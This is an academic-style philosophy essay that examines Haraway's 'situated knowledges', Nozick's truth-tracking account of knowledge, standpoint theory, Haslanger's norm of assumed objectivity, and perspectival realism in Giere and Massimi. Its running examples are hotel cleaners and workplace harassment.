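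The premise about seeing is true of eyes and cameras. Haraway extends it to all knowledge by metaphor, and the extension is safe if it means only that every claim comes from somebody using some set of concepts. But that person's position may make no difference that anyone else needs to know about. A reader can check a proof that there is no largest prime number without knowing who wrote it or why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that feminist epistemologists do not treat as gendered the knowledge that 2+2=4 or that grass is green. How much a position matters varies with the subject, and we can't use the metaphor of vision to determine this in a given case.

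The claim that a hidden position prevents accountability is too strong. Suppose a report states that few cleaners are in pain but omits that the figure comes from managers' complaint files. Readers then cannot ask the most useful question, whether cleaners in pain complain. They can still test the figure by running their own survey, just as astronomers with a good enough telescope could have tested an unsigned report of a star's parallax. Hiding a position rules out criticism of how someone reached a claim, but it protects the claim completely only when nobody else can investigate the matter, for example because the event is over or the data are secret.

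Whether objectivity requires accountability depends on what "objectivity" means. In Douglas's interactive sense, people must have argued a matter out, so objectivity requires accountability almost by definition. If objectivity means faithfulness to facts, it does not require accountability, because an accurate claim remains accurate when its author refuses to explain it. Accountability could then only be a means of getting accurate claims, and someone would have to show that it works.

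Calling people to account can mean asking them to give reasons for believing a claim or holding them responsible for its effects on others. Haraway wanted both, and remarked that in traditional terms the issue was perhaps more about ethics and politics than epistemology. An analyst who identifies a building in a satellite image may have excellent reasons for the identification and still be morally responsible for helping an air force bomb it. That responsibility has no bearing on whether the identification was correct. The premise that objectivity requires accountability is much more plausible if accountability means giving reasons, but some of the essay's force comes from the moral meaning.

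### Accountability and accuracy

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that openness about one's position is necessary for objectivity. They don't show that it is enough, and a researcher can disclose her position fully and still be wrong.

Suppose the investigator who relied on complaint files reports that 25 in every 100 cleaners are in pain. She discloses that the hotel paid her, which files she used, and that she assumed every cleaner in pain complains. Despite this openness, her figure is wrong and should be about 75.

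The investigator's openness about her source helps others correct her estimate. She found that 25 of every hundred cleaners complained of pain, and took that to be the number in pain, which assumes that everyone in pain complains. A reader who knows that she used complaint files, and that only about a third of cleaners in pain complain, can divide 25 by one third and get about 75, assuming nobody complains without being in pain. Without the disclosure, the reader would not know that the figure needed this correction. But the disclosure doesn't include the share of cleaners in pain who complain, which somebody has to learn by asking cleaners.

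Researchers can also disclose only what they are aware of. Haraway wrote that we are not immediately present to ourselves, so even people's testimony about their own position needs interpretation. Trächtler reports that she has since complained that some readers take "situated" to mean only a person's identifying marks and literal location, a reading she found "a little flat". In their introduction to *Savoirs situés* (2026), a new French edition of Haraway's essay, the editors Baptiste Lanaspeze and Marin Schaffner similarly complain that people increasingly invoke the term when they list their gender, race and class, as if such a list were itself knowledge. The list may be relevant, but readers can't tell from it whether the author assumed that cleaners who are in pain complain.

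Criticism from others can uncover assumptions that a researcher has missed, but this depends on who the critics are. The investigator, the managers and the insurers could discuss the complaint files openly and hold one another accountable, yet all wrongly assume that people in pain complain. Haraway's argument therefore needs an account of whose perspectives to bring in and how the facts can overturn an agreement.

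### Which perspectives to seek

"Not just any partial perspective will do," Haraway wrote. She thought there was good reason to prefer the perspectives of subjugated people, those over whom others have power. The fairly specific advantage she claimed for them was "a decent chance to be on to the god trick", because they know from experience how people who claim to see everything can overlook or deny what is inconvenient. A cleaner who reads a report that few of her colleagues are in pain may realize at once that nobody asked them. She then has good reason to reject the report, but not necessarily to hold any particular view of what causes the pain.

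Haraway also denied that the perspectives of the subjugated are "innocent". They are as open to criticism and reinterpretation as any others, and she warned more powerful people against romanticizing them or claiming to speak from them. She said that learning to see from below takes at least as much skill as the most advanced scientific imaging. There is also no single view from below, since nobody can occupy every subjugated position at once. A union that wants to know how cleaning affects its members can't treat one cleaner's answer as the truth about them all.

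Haraway said that objectivity was impossible from only one standpoint, that of "the master". She seems to have meant a way of claiming authority, in which someone professes to see everything and accepts no questions about how, rather than a social rank. She added that subjugated people sometimes scramble into the master's position too, and a claim about rank would be false, because a hotel owner can survey the staff and publish an accurate report. On that reading, the exclusion follows from her definition of objectivity and bars no group of people from inquiry.

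Haraway's positive advice is harder to apply. She tells inquirers to look for points of view that could yield knowledge for building a world "less organized by axes of domination", but says that nobody can know in advance which these are. A perspective might inspire political change and still give a false picture of how things are, so inquirers would need some further check on its accuracy.

### The world as an active party

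The essay comes closest to such a check in its claim that the world takes an active part in inquiry. Haraway rejected the picture of an object of knowledge as inert material that the knower can use at will. Her point is easy to see in the social sciences. Cleaners can decide what to tell a manager, and researchers who treat them as passive sources of data will get the wrong answer. Haraway extended the idea to every science. She called research a conversation with the world and compared the world to Coyote, a trickster in the stories of Native American peoples of the Southwest. She wrote that researchers can give up mastery and still seek fidelity, but should expect the world to fool them.

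Trächtler considers the objection that this is trivial. Haraway drew on Bruno Latour, for whom anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor, even a hammer. Few people would deny that cells and metals are actors in that sense. Trächtler replies that Haraway also meant that objects of study can resist researchers' attempts to know them, and illustrates this with an experiment that the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad has analysed.

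In Frankfurt in 1922, Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach tested whether atoms in a magnetic field can point only in certain directions. They sent a beam of silver atoms between specially arranged magnets towards a glass plate. If the idea was right, the beam would split and leave two traces. Gerlach inspected the plate and saw nothing, but the traces appeared when Stern came near it. Stern smoked cheap cigars with a lot of sulphur in them, and the sulphur turned the silver on the plate into black silver sulphide. Barad therefore redrew the diagram of the apparatus to include a cigar.

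For Trächtler, the knowledge was a joint product of people, cigars and atoms, and the example shows how blurred the boundary between nature and culture is. The cigar did help to make the traces visible, and better-paid physicists might have missed them. But sulphur blackens silver wherever the silver is, so the cigar does not explain why there were two traces rather than one. Historical accident affected whether the physicists found the result, but the atoms determined what it was. Haraway was looking for this combination of contingency and faithfulness.

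Describing the world's part in research as agency may create more problems than it solves. Trächtler doubts whether the description makes sense for OncoMouse, a mouse genetically altered and marketed for cancer research. Calling such an animal a partner in a conversation can hide that it is vulnerable and has no say in what happens to it. Researchers can also learn from the mouse without its being a partner. Its tumour may grow when they expected it to shrink, and truth-tracking requires only this kind of resistance, provided they don't ignore it.

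### Was Haraway a realist?

In the simplest sense, a realist about science holds that the world exists independently of what we think about it and that scientists can find out what it is like. It is hard to say whether Haraway was a realist in this sense. She wrote that the goal was "better accounts of the world", but also that her approach was "not a version of 'realism'" and that "'objects' do not preexist as such".

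On a constructionist reading, Haraway meant that inquiry helps bring its objects into existence. She called objects "boundary projects" and said that people draw boundaries through "mapping practices". In a later essay that Trächtler quotes, she denied that organisms are already there, with established boundaries, for the right instrument to record. In *A Giant Bumptious Litter* (2019), an interview in Logic, she rejected the idea that the world consists of units that then enter into relations, saying instead that "it's relationality all the way down". On this reading, it is hard to explain what an account could be faithful to. Haraway also complained in 1988 that reducing the objects of physics or biology to products of discourse loses too much, including the body itself.

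A moderate realist reading emphasizes "as such". The world exists before anyone investigates it, but it isn't already divided into the objects that researchers name. Biologists, for example, can count a lichen as one organism or as a fungus and an alga living together. Their choice changes how many organisms they count, but the alga photosynthesizes either way. This reading fits Haraway's reason for rejecting realism, which was that it had proved a poor way of engaging with the world's activity. She objects to treating the world as passive, which assumes that there is a world to engage with.

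Other passages support the moderate reading too. In *Primate Visions* (1989), her history of research on monkeys and apes, Haraway described facts as types of stories but added that "not just anything can emerge as fact". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her tributes to feminist scientists who worked by empiricist standards set her apart from other feminist postmodernists. She later described the organisms that biologists study in laboratories as "made but not made up".

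Trächtler places Haraway beyond both realism and radical constructivism because she saw nature as something that humans and non-humans make together. This is close to how Haraway describes herself, but it leaves the main question open. A moderate realist can accept the account if non-humans contribute something that people cannot alter by describing it differently. Otherwise, it is hard to see how the account differs from constructivism.

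Haraway's later remarks don't settle the matter, because she has said she adapts her language to her audience. She told Logic about a conference in Brazil where the hyena researcher Stephen Glickman took her and Latour aside and asked, "do you believe in reality?" The question shocked her because she thought it made reality a matter of inner conviction, and she preferred to ask whether things hold. But in the same interview she said she often uses the language of representation in public, and defends a less ambitious idea of objectivity, to work with scientists against threats such as climate change denial. A critic could therefore discount her more realist statements as diplomacy.

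The moderate reading still makes better sense of the 1988 essay as a whole, because Haraway could not solve the problem she set herself without it. Asking whether things hold cannot fully replace asking whether claims are true. The navigator's assumption that the stars lie on a turning sphere holds very well at sea, even though it is false. We need to know where the stars are to explain why the assumption holds there and fails elsewhere.

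### The charge of relativism

In *Higher Superstition* (1994), the biologist Paul Gross and the mathematician Norman Levitt attacked what they called the academic left for its hostility to science. According to Labinger and Weininger (1995), who reviewed the book for chemists, their targets included feminist critics as well as sociologists and historians who thought that scientific knowledge was socially constructed and did not reflect the real world. The physicist Taner Edis shared their alarm in a sympathetic review, describing a "cognitive relativism" in the wider intellectual culture under which Atlantis was as well supported as Rome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gross and Levitt among the critics who accuse feminist epistemologists of treating science as merely an exercise of patriarchal power, and of concluding that they may as well join in and impose their own beliefs.

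The charge of relativism is mostly wrong as a description of *Situated Knowledges*. Haraway expressly rejects the idea that all positions are equal, and says she wants reliable accounts of things that are "not reducible to power moves". Her opening pages mockingly summarize the strong constructionist view, in which science is "a contestable text and a power field", and she says that the more she describes this view, the more nervous she gets. A reader who saw only the summary could easily attribute to her the position she was trying to leave.

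Haraway accepts some of the blame for such misreadings. She told Logic that she and her colleagues had "invited" them and should have engaged with their critics more slowly and carefully. She also said they had never held that truth depends on one's perspective. In a podcast interview with For the Wild, she described her position as "relationality, not relativism" and said its purpose was to affirm strong truths. She made these statements decades later, with a reputation to defend, but they agree with what she wrote in 1988.

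The sociologist Brian Martin defended the constructivists differently, objecting that Gross and Levitt's basic approach was to attack them for not being positivists. Even if he is right about the book, one doesn't have to be a positivist to worry about relativism. Haraway's essay gives some reason for worry, because rejecting relativism is easier than showing how to avoid it. She holds that disputes over what counts as rational knowledge are grounded in politics and ethics, so an opponent with different politics may ask why her standards should apply to anyone else. If her only answer were that her standards help to reduce domination, people who disagreed about politics would have no common way to settle the facts.

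Haraway proposes that people with different ways of knowing should meet in what she calls contact zones. She told For the Wild that scientists in these zones should not assume in advance that they have the Truth with a capital T, though they may hold on to strong truth claims, and that everyone should expect the encounter to change them. This is good advice for people who have not yet listened to each other. But suppose a hotel's doctor blames the cleaners' back pain on their age and the cleaners blame the mattresses. They may state their positions openly, listen to each other and still disagree. To learn who is right, they would need evidence that differs depending on the cause, for instance from comparing cleaners of the same age who lift different numbers of mattresses.

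## What it takes to track the truth

The comparison of cleaners could settle the argument with the hotel's doctor because its result would depend on what causes the pain. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this kind of dependence part of his definition of knowledge in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a shortened version of work he published in 1981. He held that to know something is to have a belief that "tracks the truth".

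### Nozick's conditions

Let p be a claim, such as "this cleaner is in pain", and let S be a person who uses a method M to decide whether p is true. Write B for "S believes p by M". In the simplest case, where S uses only one method, S knows p if four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. B: S believes p by M.
3. not-p → not-B: if p were false and S used M to decide the matter, S would not come to believe p by M.
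4. p → B: if p were true in slightly altered circumstances and S used M, S would still believe p by M.

Philosophers call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence, as Williams (2017) explains in *Still Stuck on the Backward Clock*. In their introduction to a collection of essays on sensitivity, Becker and Black describe sensitivity as a capacity to tell situations in which p is true from those in which it is false. They trace the idea to earlier work by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman.

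The arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". It concerns only situations that would or might have arisen, not remote ones. In an example Nozick discusses, a driver called Henry sees a barn from the road. If the area is full of papier-mâché copies that would fool him, Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because if it weren't a barn it might well be a copy. If the only copies are in another country, they don't affect whether he knows. A critic of situated knowledge must therefore show that a perspective would or might have misled someone in the circumstances, not just that it conceivably could.

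Adherence excludes beliefs that are true by luck. In an example that Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report that someone has killed a country's dictator, and then all the media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and keeps the true belief. If the dictator had lived, they would not have believed in the killing, so the belief is sensitive. But it fails adherence, because they would have given it up after hearing a single denial, as everyone else did.

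### Why the method matters

Nozick added the method of forming a belief to his conditions for knowledge to handle cases like this one. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, he would have stayed at home and the family would have told her he was well, so she would have believed it anyway. Yet when she sees him, she surely knows that he is well. Nozick therefore holds her method fixed. If he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed.

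The conditions don't require that everyone be able to use the method. The grandmother's sister, who hears about the boy by telephone, can't look at him, but that doesn't weaken the grandmother's knowledge. Similarly, a cleaner whose colleagues answer her frankly has a method that their manager lacks. Although her method depends on her position, its results can still depend on the facts.

However, it is often unclear how to describe a method. Kaminash points out in *When Sensitivity Conflicts with Closure* that Nozick's account needs rules for this, as Nozick recognized. Without them, an investigator who relied on complaint files could say that her method was to read the files of hotels where everyone in pain complains. That method would never understate the number in pain, but she would have to ask the cleaners to know whether she was using it. A reasonable rule is that researchers may describe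 a method only in terms of things they can check when they use it.

### The objection from closure

The best-known objection to Nozick is that he rejected closure, the plausible principle that someone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, can come to know q by deducing it. Nozick knew that he was awake on a chair in Jerusalem. This implies that he was not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while someone stimulated his brain to make him think he was in Jerusalem. But if he had been in the tank, he would still have believed that he wasn't, so by condition 3 he didn't know that he wasn't in the tank.

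Nozick counted this as a merit, because it concedes something to sceptics without giving up ordinary knowledge. Saul Kripke gave an example where the result is harder to accept. Peg is looking at a red barn in a place where people can fake barns of any colour except red. If there were no red barn in front of her, she would not believe there was one, so on Nozick's account she knows that there is a red barn. But if there were no barn at all, she might mistake a white fake for one, so she doesn't know that there is a barn. Nozick's defenders can reply that Peg forms both beliefs by the same method, recognizing something red and barn-shaped, and that this method could not lead her to mistake a fake for a barn. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends a version of tracking that keeps closure, based on whether a person's reasons for a belief would have existed if the belief were false.

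The objection is serious for anyone who wants to define knowledge. It matters less to those who want to test research methods, but they still need to be careful, because a result can pass the test while something it implies fails. Suppose an investigator correctly concludes from interviews that a hotel's cleaners are in pain. It follows that they have not all agreed to invent the pain. But if they had agreed to do so, they would have given the same answers, and she would still have believed them. Her interviews therefore can't establish that the cleaners are honest, and she would need another method for that, such as medical examinations.

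### Safety and reliability

In 1999 the philosopher Ernest Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if B → p, meaning that if S were to believe p by M, p would be true. This resembles sensitivity stated backwards, but a belief can have one property without the other. In Sosa's example, someone drops a rubbish bag down the chute of a tall building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The belief is not sensitive, because the person would still hold it if the bag got stuck on the way. But it is safe, because bags hardly ever get stuck, and most people would call it knowledge.

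Safety seems to fit this case better, but whether a belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong, depends heavily on the surroundings. An inspector who reports that there is no smallpox in a village has a safe belief, even without leaving home, because smallpox no longer circulates anywhere. A critic who suspects that researchers' perspectives settle their results in advance is asking instead about sensitivity, which is whether the method would have revealed an error if there had been one.

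Reliability is the share of a method's results that are true over a stated range of cases. It is easier to measure than sensitivity or safety because it requires only a count of actual successes and failures. But high reliability may be due more to the surroundings than to the method.

### Coverage and accuracy

Suppose 30 of 100 workplaces have harassment. Observer A is sure that harassment doesn't happen and reports none anywhere. Observer B relies on people she knows, so she gets into only 40 of the workplaces. Of those, 12 have harassment. She finds 11 of the 12 and wrongly reports harassment in one other workplace.

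| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces covered | 100 | 40 |
| Covered workplaces with harassment | 30 | 12 |
| Cases found | 0 | 11 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 |
| Correct reports | 70 | 38 |
| Accuracy within coverage | 70% | 95% |

A covers everything and makes nearly twice as many correct reports as B. But A would have written the same report whether every workplace had harassment or none did. B's report is limited, but it depends on the facts.

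Accuracy alone is a poor guide to this difference. If only 5 of the 100 workplaces had harassment, A would be right about 95% of them, as accurate as B, without changing anything. Looking separately at workplaces with and without harassment is more informative. B reports harassment in 92% of the covered workplaces that have it and in about 4% of those that don't. For A, both figures are zero, so A's reports can't help anyone tell the two kinds of workplace apart.

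These rates bear on Nozick's conditions but are not the same thing. If both observers correctly report no harassment in a workplace, A's belief satisfies adherence but isn't sensitive, because A would have reported no harassment even if there had been some. B's belief is sensitive if she would have found harassment had there been any. Her success in 11 of 12 other workplaces is evidence that she would have, but she might have missed it here if, for example, the only person she knows there works at night and hears nothing about the day shift.

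An observer can also achieve good rates by luck. Imagine an observer C who reports harassment wherever the front door is green. By coincidence, 11 of the 12 workplaces with harassment have green doors, and so does one of the other 28. C's rates match B's, but if the harassment at one of those 11 had never happened, its door would still have been green and C would still have reported harassment. To infer sensitivity from good rates, we need to explain why the method works. B's method works because people who have suffered harassment tell someone they trust.

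### Where a perspective enters

A researcher's perspective can affect the question she asks, the cases she covers, the concepts she uses, the amount of evidence she requires and how her method responds to the facts. If her method fails to respond to the facts, her research fails to track the truth. The other four effects are often harmless, but each can cause this failure.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist epistemology, conservatives who study women's poverty are more likely to ask about divorce, and feminists are more likely to ask about women's exclusion from better-paid jobs. Both may be causes, and either group could discover that its suspected cause makes no difference, so the choice of question leaves the answer open. Inquiry stops being sensitive to the truth when its question excludes some of the possible answers. Someone who asks only which of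 women's own choices made them poor cannot report that none of those choices did.

Limited coverage does no harm as long as nobody treats missing data as evidence that there was no harassment. B makes no claim about the 60 workplaces she couldn't enter. A reader who assumes they are free of harassment will be wrong about 18 of them, and would have assumed the same if all 60 had harassment. Coverage can also depend on what is being studied. If employers with harassment to hide keep researchers out, an investigator could be right about every workplace she enters and still find no harassment, however much there was.

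Concepts affect what a result means. As with the definitions of injury, a narrower definition of harassment will give a lower number, but the number would still change if the behaviour changed. The encyclopedia entry gives disease as an example of a concept that depends partly on judgements about human welfare. A doctor who accepts this still has to examine a patient to decide whether the patient has tuberculosis. A concept becomes a problem when it leaves nothing that could count against a claim. If an investigator treats complaints as evidence of harassment, and denials as evidence of fear and therefore of harassment, she will find harassment whether people report it or deny it.

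The amount of evidence a researcher requires affects which errors she makes. B could report harassment when one person describes it or wait until three people do. Waiting would make false alarms rarer and missed cases more common. It would therefore tend to make her more sensitive when she concludes that there is harassment and less sensitive when she concludes that there is none. Which error is more important to avoid depends partly on how much harm each would do. The threshold removes sensitivity altogether only if evidence could never change the observer's conclusion. An observer who accepts only a signed confession, for example, will in practice do no better than A.

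A perspective can make a method less responsive to the facts, as A's certainty does, or more responsive. B found 11 of 12 cases because people trusted her, and a stranger asking the same questions might have found two. Kukla (2008) defines objectivity in the broadest sense as "epistemic accountability to the real". According to Kukla, standpoint theorists treat it as largely an empirical question which positions give the best access to the facts in a particular inquiry. If objectivity is accountability of this kind, B's dependence on her position does not make her research less objective.

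B might also be a partisan who works for a trade union and hopes to embarrass employers. Her motive is a reason to check her work, but her reports fail to be sensitive to the truth only if she would have reported harassment where there was none. She correctly cleared 27 of the 28 workplaces without harassment, which is good evidence that she generally would not. A sincere observer with no stake in the outcome could still do as badly as A.

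### True statements that mislead

Tracking each fact separately is not always enough. In 1995 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that an account can consist entirely of truths and still give a biased picture of the whole. Hoyningen-Huene's report on a demonstration is misleading in this way because it dwells on the rioters.

Suppose a magazine prints B's stories of harassment at five workplaces. Every story is correct, and B would not have told it if nothing had happened there. Readers conclude that harassment is normal at work, but the magazine could have printed the same stories if these had been the only cases in all 100 workplaces. The readers' conclusion therefore doesn't track the truth about workplaces in general, even though each story tracks the truth about its own workplace.

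If the magazine also claims that its stories are representative, it needs a separate method to support that claim. An investigator could study 40 of the 100 workplaces, chosen at random. On average, the sample would include 12 workplaces with harassment if 30 of the 100 had it, but only 2 if 5 of the 100 did. A difference across the 100 workplaces would usually show up in the sample.

B reported harassment in 12 of her 40 workplaces, or 30%, which is exactly the share among all 100. Her 40 workplaces were not a random sample. The figures matched because her false alarm happened to offset the case she missed, and because harassment happened to be as common in the workplaces she could enter as in the rest. If the other 60 had been free of harassment, the true share would have been 12%, and B would still have found 30%. She has good grounds for her claims about the 40 workplaces but none, so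 far, for a claim about all 100.

As with the report on the demonstration, whether a selection is fair depends on the question. The five worst cases would be a fair selection for an article about how bad harassment can get. An average can also mislead, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a way of life that benefits a population on the whole may harm some groups within it. Members of those groups would do badly to follow the average, however accurately researchers had measured it. Once a researcher has stated her question, the facts determine whether her selection gives a fair answer.

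### Research that helps to produce its findings

In the workplace example, the observers only report what happens. Observers sometimes help to cause what they report, which is a more literal way of making an object of study than Haraway had in mind when she denied that objects pre-exist as such. Sally Haslanger (2019), in *On Being Objective and Being Objectified*, an essay that dates from 1993, examines how people can then draw false conclusions from true observations. She blames a norm that she calls assumed objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* divides it into four rules:

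- Treat any genuine regularity in how things behave as a consequence of their nature.
- Adjust your decisions to the natures of things.
- Count a regularity as genuine only if the circumstances were normal, your social position did not affect your observations, and you did not influence what you observed.
- Assume that every regularity you observe meets these requirements.

Närvänen (2020), in *A Non-Moral Critique of the Norm of Assumed Objectivity*, illustrates the norm with two examples. In the first, a gardener finds that begonias die when watered with ammonia, no matter who waters them, where or when. She concludes that the nature of begonias and ammonia explains this, and stops using ammonia. She has checked that the regularity is genuine, so she doesn't need the norm of assuming that it is. In the second, teachers notice that boys at their school do better than girls in mathematics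 tests. They assume that nothing about the school explains the difference, attribute it to inborn ability, and decide that extra training for girls would be a waste of time.

The teachers' observation and their conclusion are separate claims. Their belief about the marks is sensitive, because if the girls had done as well as the boys, the teachers would have seen it in the marks. But if the school's teaching caused the gap, the marks would be the same and the teachers would still conclude that the gap was inborn. Närvänen similarly criticizes the norm, arguing that it leads to beliefs about how things are by nature, which fail to track the truth.

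Haslanger is mainly concerned with men's power over women. Following MacKinnon, she describes a situation in which men want women to be submissive and have the power to make them so. An observer who reports that the women behave submissively is right, but is wrong to add that they do so by nature. The mistake also protects the arrangement that led to it, because trying to change what people are by nature seems pointless.

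According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rae Langton goes further and argues that even the true belief that women are submissive is unjustified, because men have arranged the world to fit their belief when they should have fitted their belief to the world. Evangelia Papadaki replied in 2008 that the norm doesn't lead to such true but unjustified beliefs. As Närvänen recounts her argument, women had to be made submissive before anyone could observe that they were, and the norm did not make them submissive.

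Whether Langton's criticism applies depends on how the observer came to hold the belief. A man who believed that women were submissive before he met any, and would have kept believing it whatever they did, is not tracking their behaviour, even if he later forces them to fit his belief. A visitor who sees how the women behave, and would have noticed if they behaved differently, is tracking their behaviour. Papadaki is right about the visitor, who is wrong only if he adds that the women are submissive "by nature".

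Critics may also doubt that anyone accepts such a crude norm. According to notes on Haslanger's essay from a course at Middlebury College, it is almost certainly too strong, since most rational people know that some correlations are spurious. The norm does seem unfair as a description of what scientists would endorse. But people can follow it without endorsing it, by forgetting to ask whether they helped to cause what they see.

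Haslanger has pointed out that an everyday sentence such as "Women are more nurturing than men" can state a statistical regularity, a claim about women's nature or a view about how women ought to be. Someone with good evidence for the statistic may therefore appear to have evidence for the claim about women's nature.

The teachers would have avoided their mistake if they had applied the rule about genuine regularities instead of assuming that they met it. They would have had to consider their own part in the results and compare girls and boys who had been taught equally well. If they act on their conclusion and give the girls less training, their school will soon have no equally well-taught girls to compare with the boys.

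## Whether truths seen from a perspective can hold for everyone

An observer's method may track the facts only because of her position. A critic can accept this but still say that her results are true only for people in that position, so nobody else has to accept them. The critic infers that if a representation (a picture, a meter reading, a sentence or a theory) depends on a perspective, its content is true only for that perspective. If this inference is good, a hotel manager can agree that the cleaners' report is true for cleaners and change nothing.

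### What depends on the perspective

Anderson (2024) gives an everyday example in *Nietzschean Perspectivism*. While writing in Mountain View, California, he could truthfully say, "San Francisco is 39 miles away." When he gave a talk in Riverside, 434 miles from San Francisco, the same sentence was false.

Anderson's position may have affected how he learned the distance, for instance if he read a road sign that nobody in Riverside could see. It certainly affected his wording, because "away" means away from the speaker. But the distance between the two cities does not depend on where the speaker is. Although people in Riverside can't truthfully repeat Anderson's sentence, they can say, "San Francisco is 39 miles from Mountain View", which is true wherever anyone says it.

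In *Cat's Whiskers* (London Review of Books), the philosopher Jerry Fodor makes a similar distinction. The content of "It's raining" depends on where and when someone says it, yet there is a fact about whether it is raining. By contrast, "Callas was better than Tebaldi", which compares two sopranos, may be true for one listener and false for another, or there may be no fact to get right.

The critic's inference works only if scientific claims are like the comparison of the sopranos. The critic can't establish this just by showing that researchers discovered something from a particular position or stated it in particular concepts.

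### Giere's perspectivism

The American philosopher Ronald Giere came closer than most to holding that scientific truth depends on a perspective. His book *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) starts from colour vision. A lemon looks yellow because of how its surface, the light and human retinas interact. An animal with different eyes may see it differently without being wrong, since what each sees depends on both the lemon and the eyes.

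Giere extended this account to instruments and then to theories, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* explains. Modern scientists observe mostly through instruments, which, like eyes, respond only to some stimuli. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show which parts are active. Scientists also build models that represent only some features of a thing. Giere treated theories as models or sets of models, so on his view Newton's laws characterize one perspective and Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism another.

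So far, "perspectival" means only "limited". A doctor who has seen only the PET scan can accept everything a colleague learns from the CAT scan. But the philosopher Michela Massimi (2017) reports in *Perspectivism* that Giere also wrote that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". Giere preferred to call a model similar to its target in certain respects and for certain purposes, because no model fits the world perfectly.

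An imperfect fit is a weak reason for making truth relative. A hotel's fire-escape plan may be out of scale and leave out the furniture, but guests can still learn from it that the stairs are on the left. That claim is simply true, however imperfect the plan. We also can't judge the plan similar to the building unless there are some facts about the building for the plan to match.

Giere denied that he was making the facts themselves relative. In *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, Massimi (2012) recounts Giere's example of the architect Filippo Brunelleschi, who painted the Baptistery in Florence. Brunelleschi stood where he had made the painting and used a mirror and a hole in the painting to compare it with the building, and the two matched. They would not have matched from elsewhere, but the Baptistery would still have been there. Massimi comments that if perspectivism means only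 that we always observe from somewhere, both realists and their opponents can accept it.

### Chakravartty's dilemma

In 2010 the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty asked what perspectivists mean when they say that we know only perspectival facts. They might mean that other facts exist but we can't know them, or that there are no other facts.

Chakravartty rejected the idea that other facts are out of reach, arguing that we often know them already. Salt dissolves in water, but not if the water is saturated. Salt has a single disposition that shows itself only in certain conditions, so we need not conclude that it is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another. Once we state the conditions, the claim holds for everyone. Likewise, "Lemons look yellow in daylight to people with normal colour vision" is true even for someone who is colour-blind.

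If all facts are perspectival, truth becomes relative. Chakravartty took this version of perspectivism to imply that the world literally changes whenever scientists change their theories, and he thought it too incoherent to take seriously. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Giere's original account doesn't mention perspectival facts, so this part of the dilemma may not apply to his view.

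A perspectivist could also reply that people cannot always state the conditions on which a result depends. Someone who has never seen saturated water won't know to mention saturation. This is a good reason for caution, but people's inability to state the conditions doesn't change what is true. Stating the perspective removes much of perspectivism's novelty, but it helps defenders of situated knowledge, because a claim made from one position can then hold for people in every other position.

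### Massimi's perspectival realism

Massimi accepts that the facts do not depend on perspectives, but argued in her 2012 paper that justification does. Her example is the physicist J. J. Thomson, who found in 1897 that a magnetic field bent cathode rays and concluded that the rays consisted of negatively charged particles. The particles' charge made his belief true, but he was justified in holding it because it fitted his other beliefs, such as that his electrometer (an instrument for measuring charge) was working properly. He could not have shown that the electrometer worked just by assuming that each reading was correct and counting it as a success.

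Thomson also believed that the particles were not electrons, and called them "corpuscles". Physicists such as Joseph Larmor then used "electron" for a structure in the ether, a medium that they thought filled space. Massimi takes the case to show that a belief can fit well with a scientist's other beliefs even though one of them, here the theory of the ether, lacks a reliable source. Whether Thomson's belief was true also depends on what "electron" means. "These particles are not electrons" was true in Larmor's sense, because the particles are not structures in an ether, but it is false in today's sense, and anyone who knows both senses can accept both verdicts.

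In *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth* (2018), Massimi separated four ways in which a scientific claim might depend on a perspective. University of Pittsburgh class slides on Massimi's paper (2020) give examples of each:

| What depends on the perspective | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim says | "It is sunny here" says different things on different days | Ptolemy and a modern astronomer would not be discussing the same thing |
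| Whether the claim is true | "The Earth orbits the sun" is true for us and false for Ptolemy | Both would be right, leaving no disagreement to settle |
| The conditions for counting it as true | "Water is a liquid with viscosity" meets the conditions in the study of fluids but not in the study of molecules | If each perspective applies only its own rules, truth slips out of reach |
| The conditions for counting it as true, but people with other perspectives can also assess it | Later physicists can assess the claim that electrons are structures in an ether | The assessors may be wrong too |

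Massimi defends the last of these. Her conditions are standards such as accuracy and testability. A community sets standards for its own claims, and later or rival communities check whether the claims still meet those standards. Greek astronomers, for example, thought that crystalline spheres carried the planets, and expected the spheres to account for stable circular orbits and agree with observations. By the time of Kepler and Newton, astronomers knew that the orbits were elliptical, and the spheres had failed by the standards of the astronomers who proposed them. Massimi concludes that the claim about the spheres was never true, even from the Greek perspective, because as far as we can tell no such spheres exist.

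Massimi also denies that the two ways of studying water conflict. Viscosity is a basic property in the study of fluids, while physicists who study molecules can derive it from the molecules' average motion. A claim about viscosity can therefore be translated from one perspective to the other. In her example, Massimi gives the viscosity of water as 1.983 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds, which is close to the figure for air. Water at room temperature is about fifty times as viscous, so her figure is wrong from either perspective.

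"Perspectival truth" may not be a good name for this view. Massimi holds that a claim is true if it corresponds to how things are, and that people need standards to find out whether it does. On that account, meeting the standards is evidence that a claim is true, not part of what makes it true. Peasants' reports of meteorites failed to meet the Paris academicians' standards, but the stones had still fallen. A realist can agree with all this, so Massimi escapes relativism by giving up much of what seemed distinctive about perspectival truth.

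Others think her earlier paper gives perspectives too small a role. *Perspectivism and the epistemology of experimentation* objects that perspectivists can't explain how experimenters produce their results if perspectives matter only for justification. Its author argues that perspectives can also affect how results are produced without making truth relative. Stern's cigar, which made the silver traces visible, is a good example.

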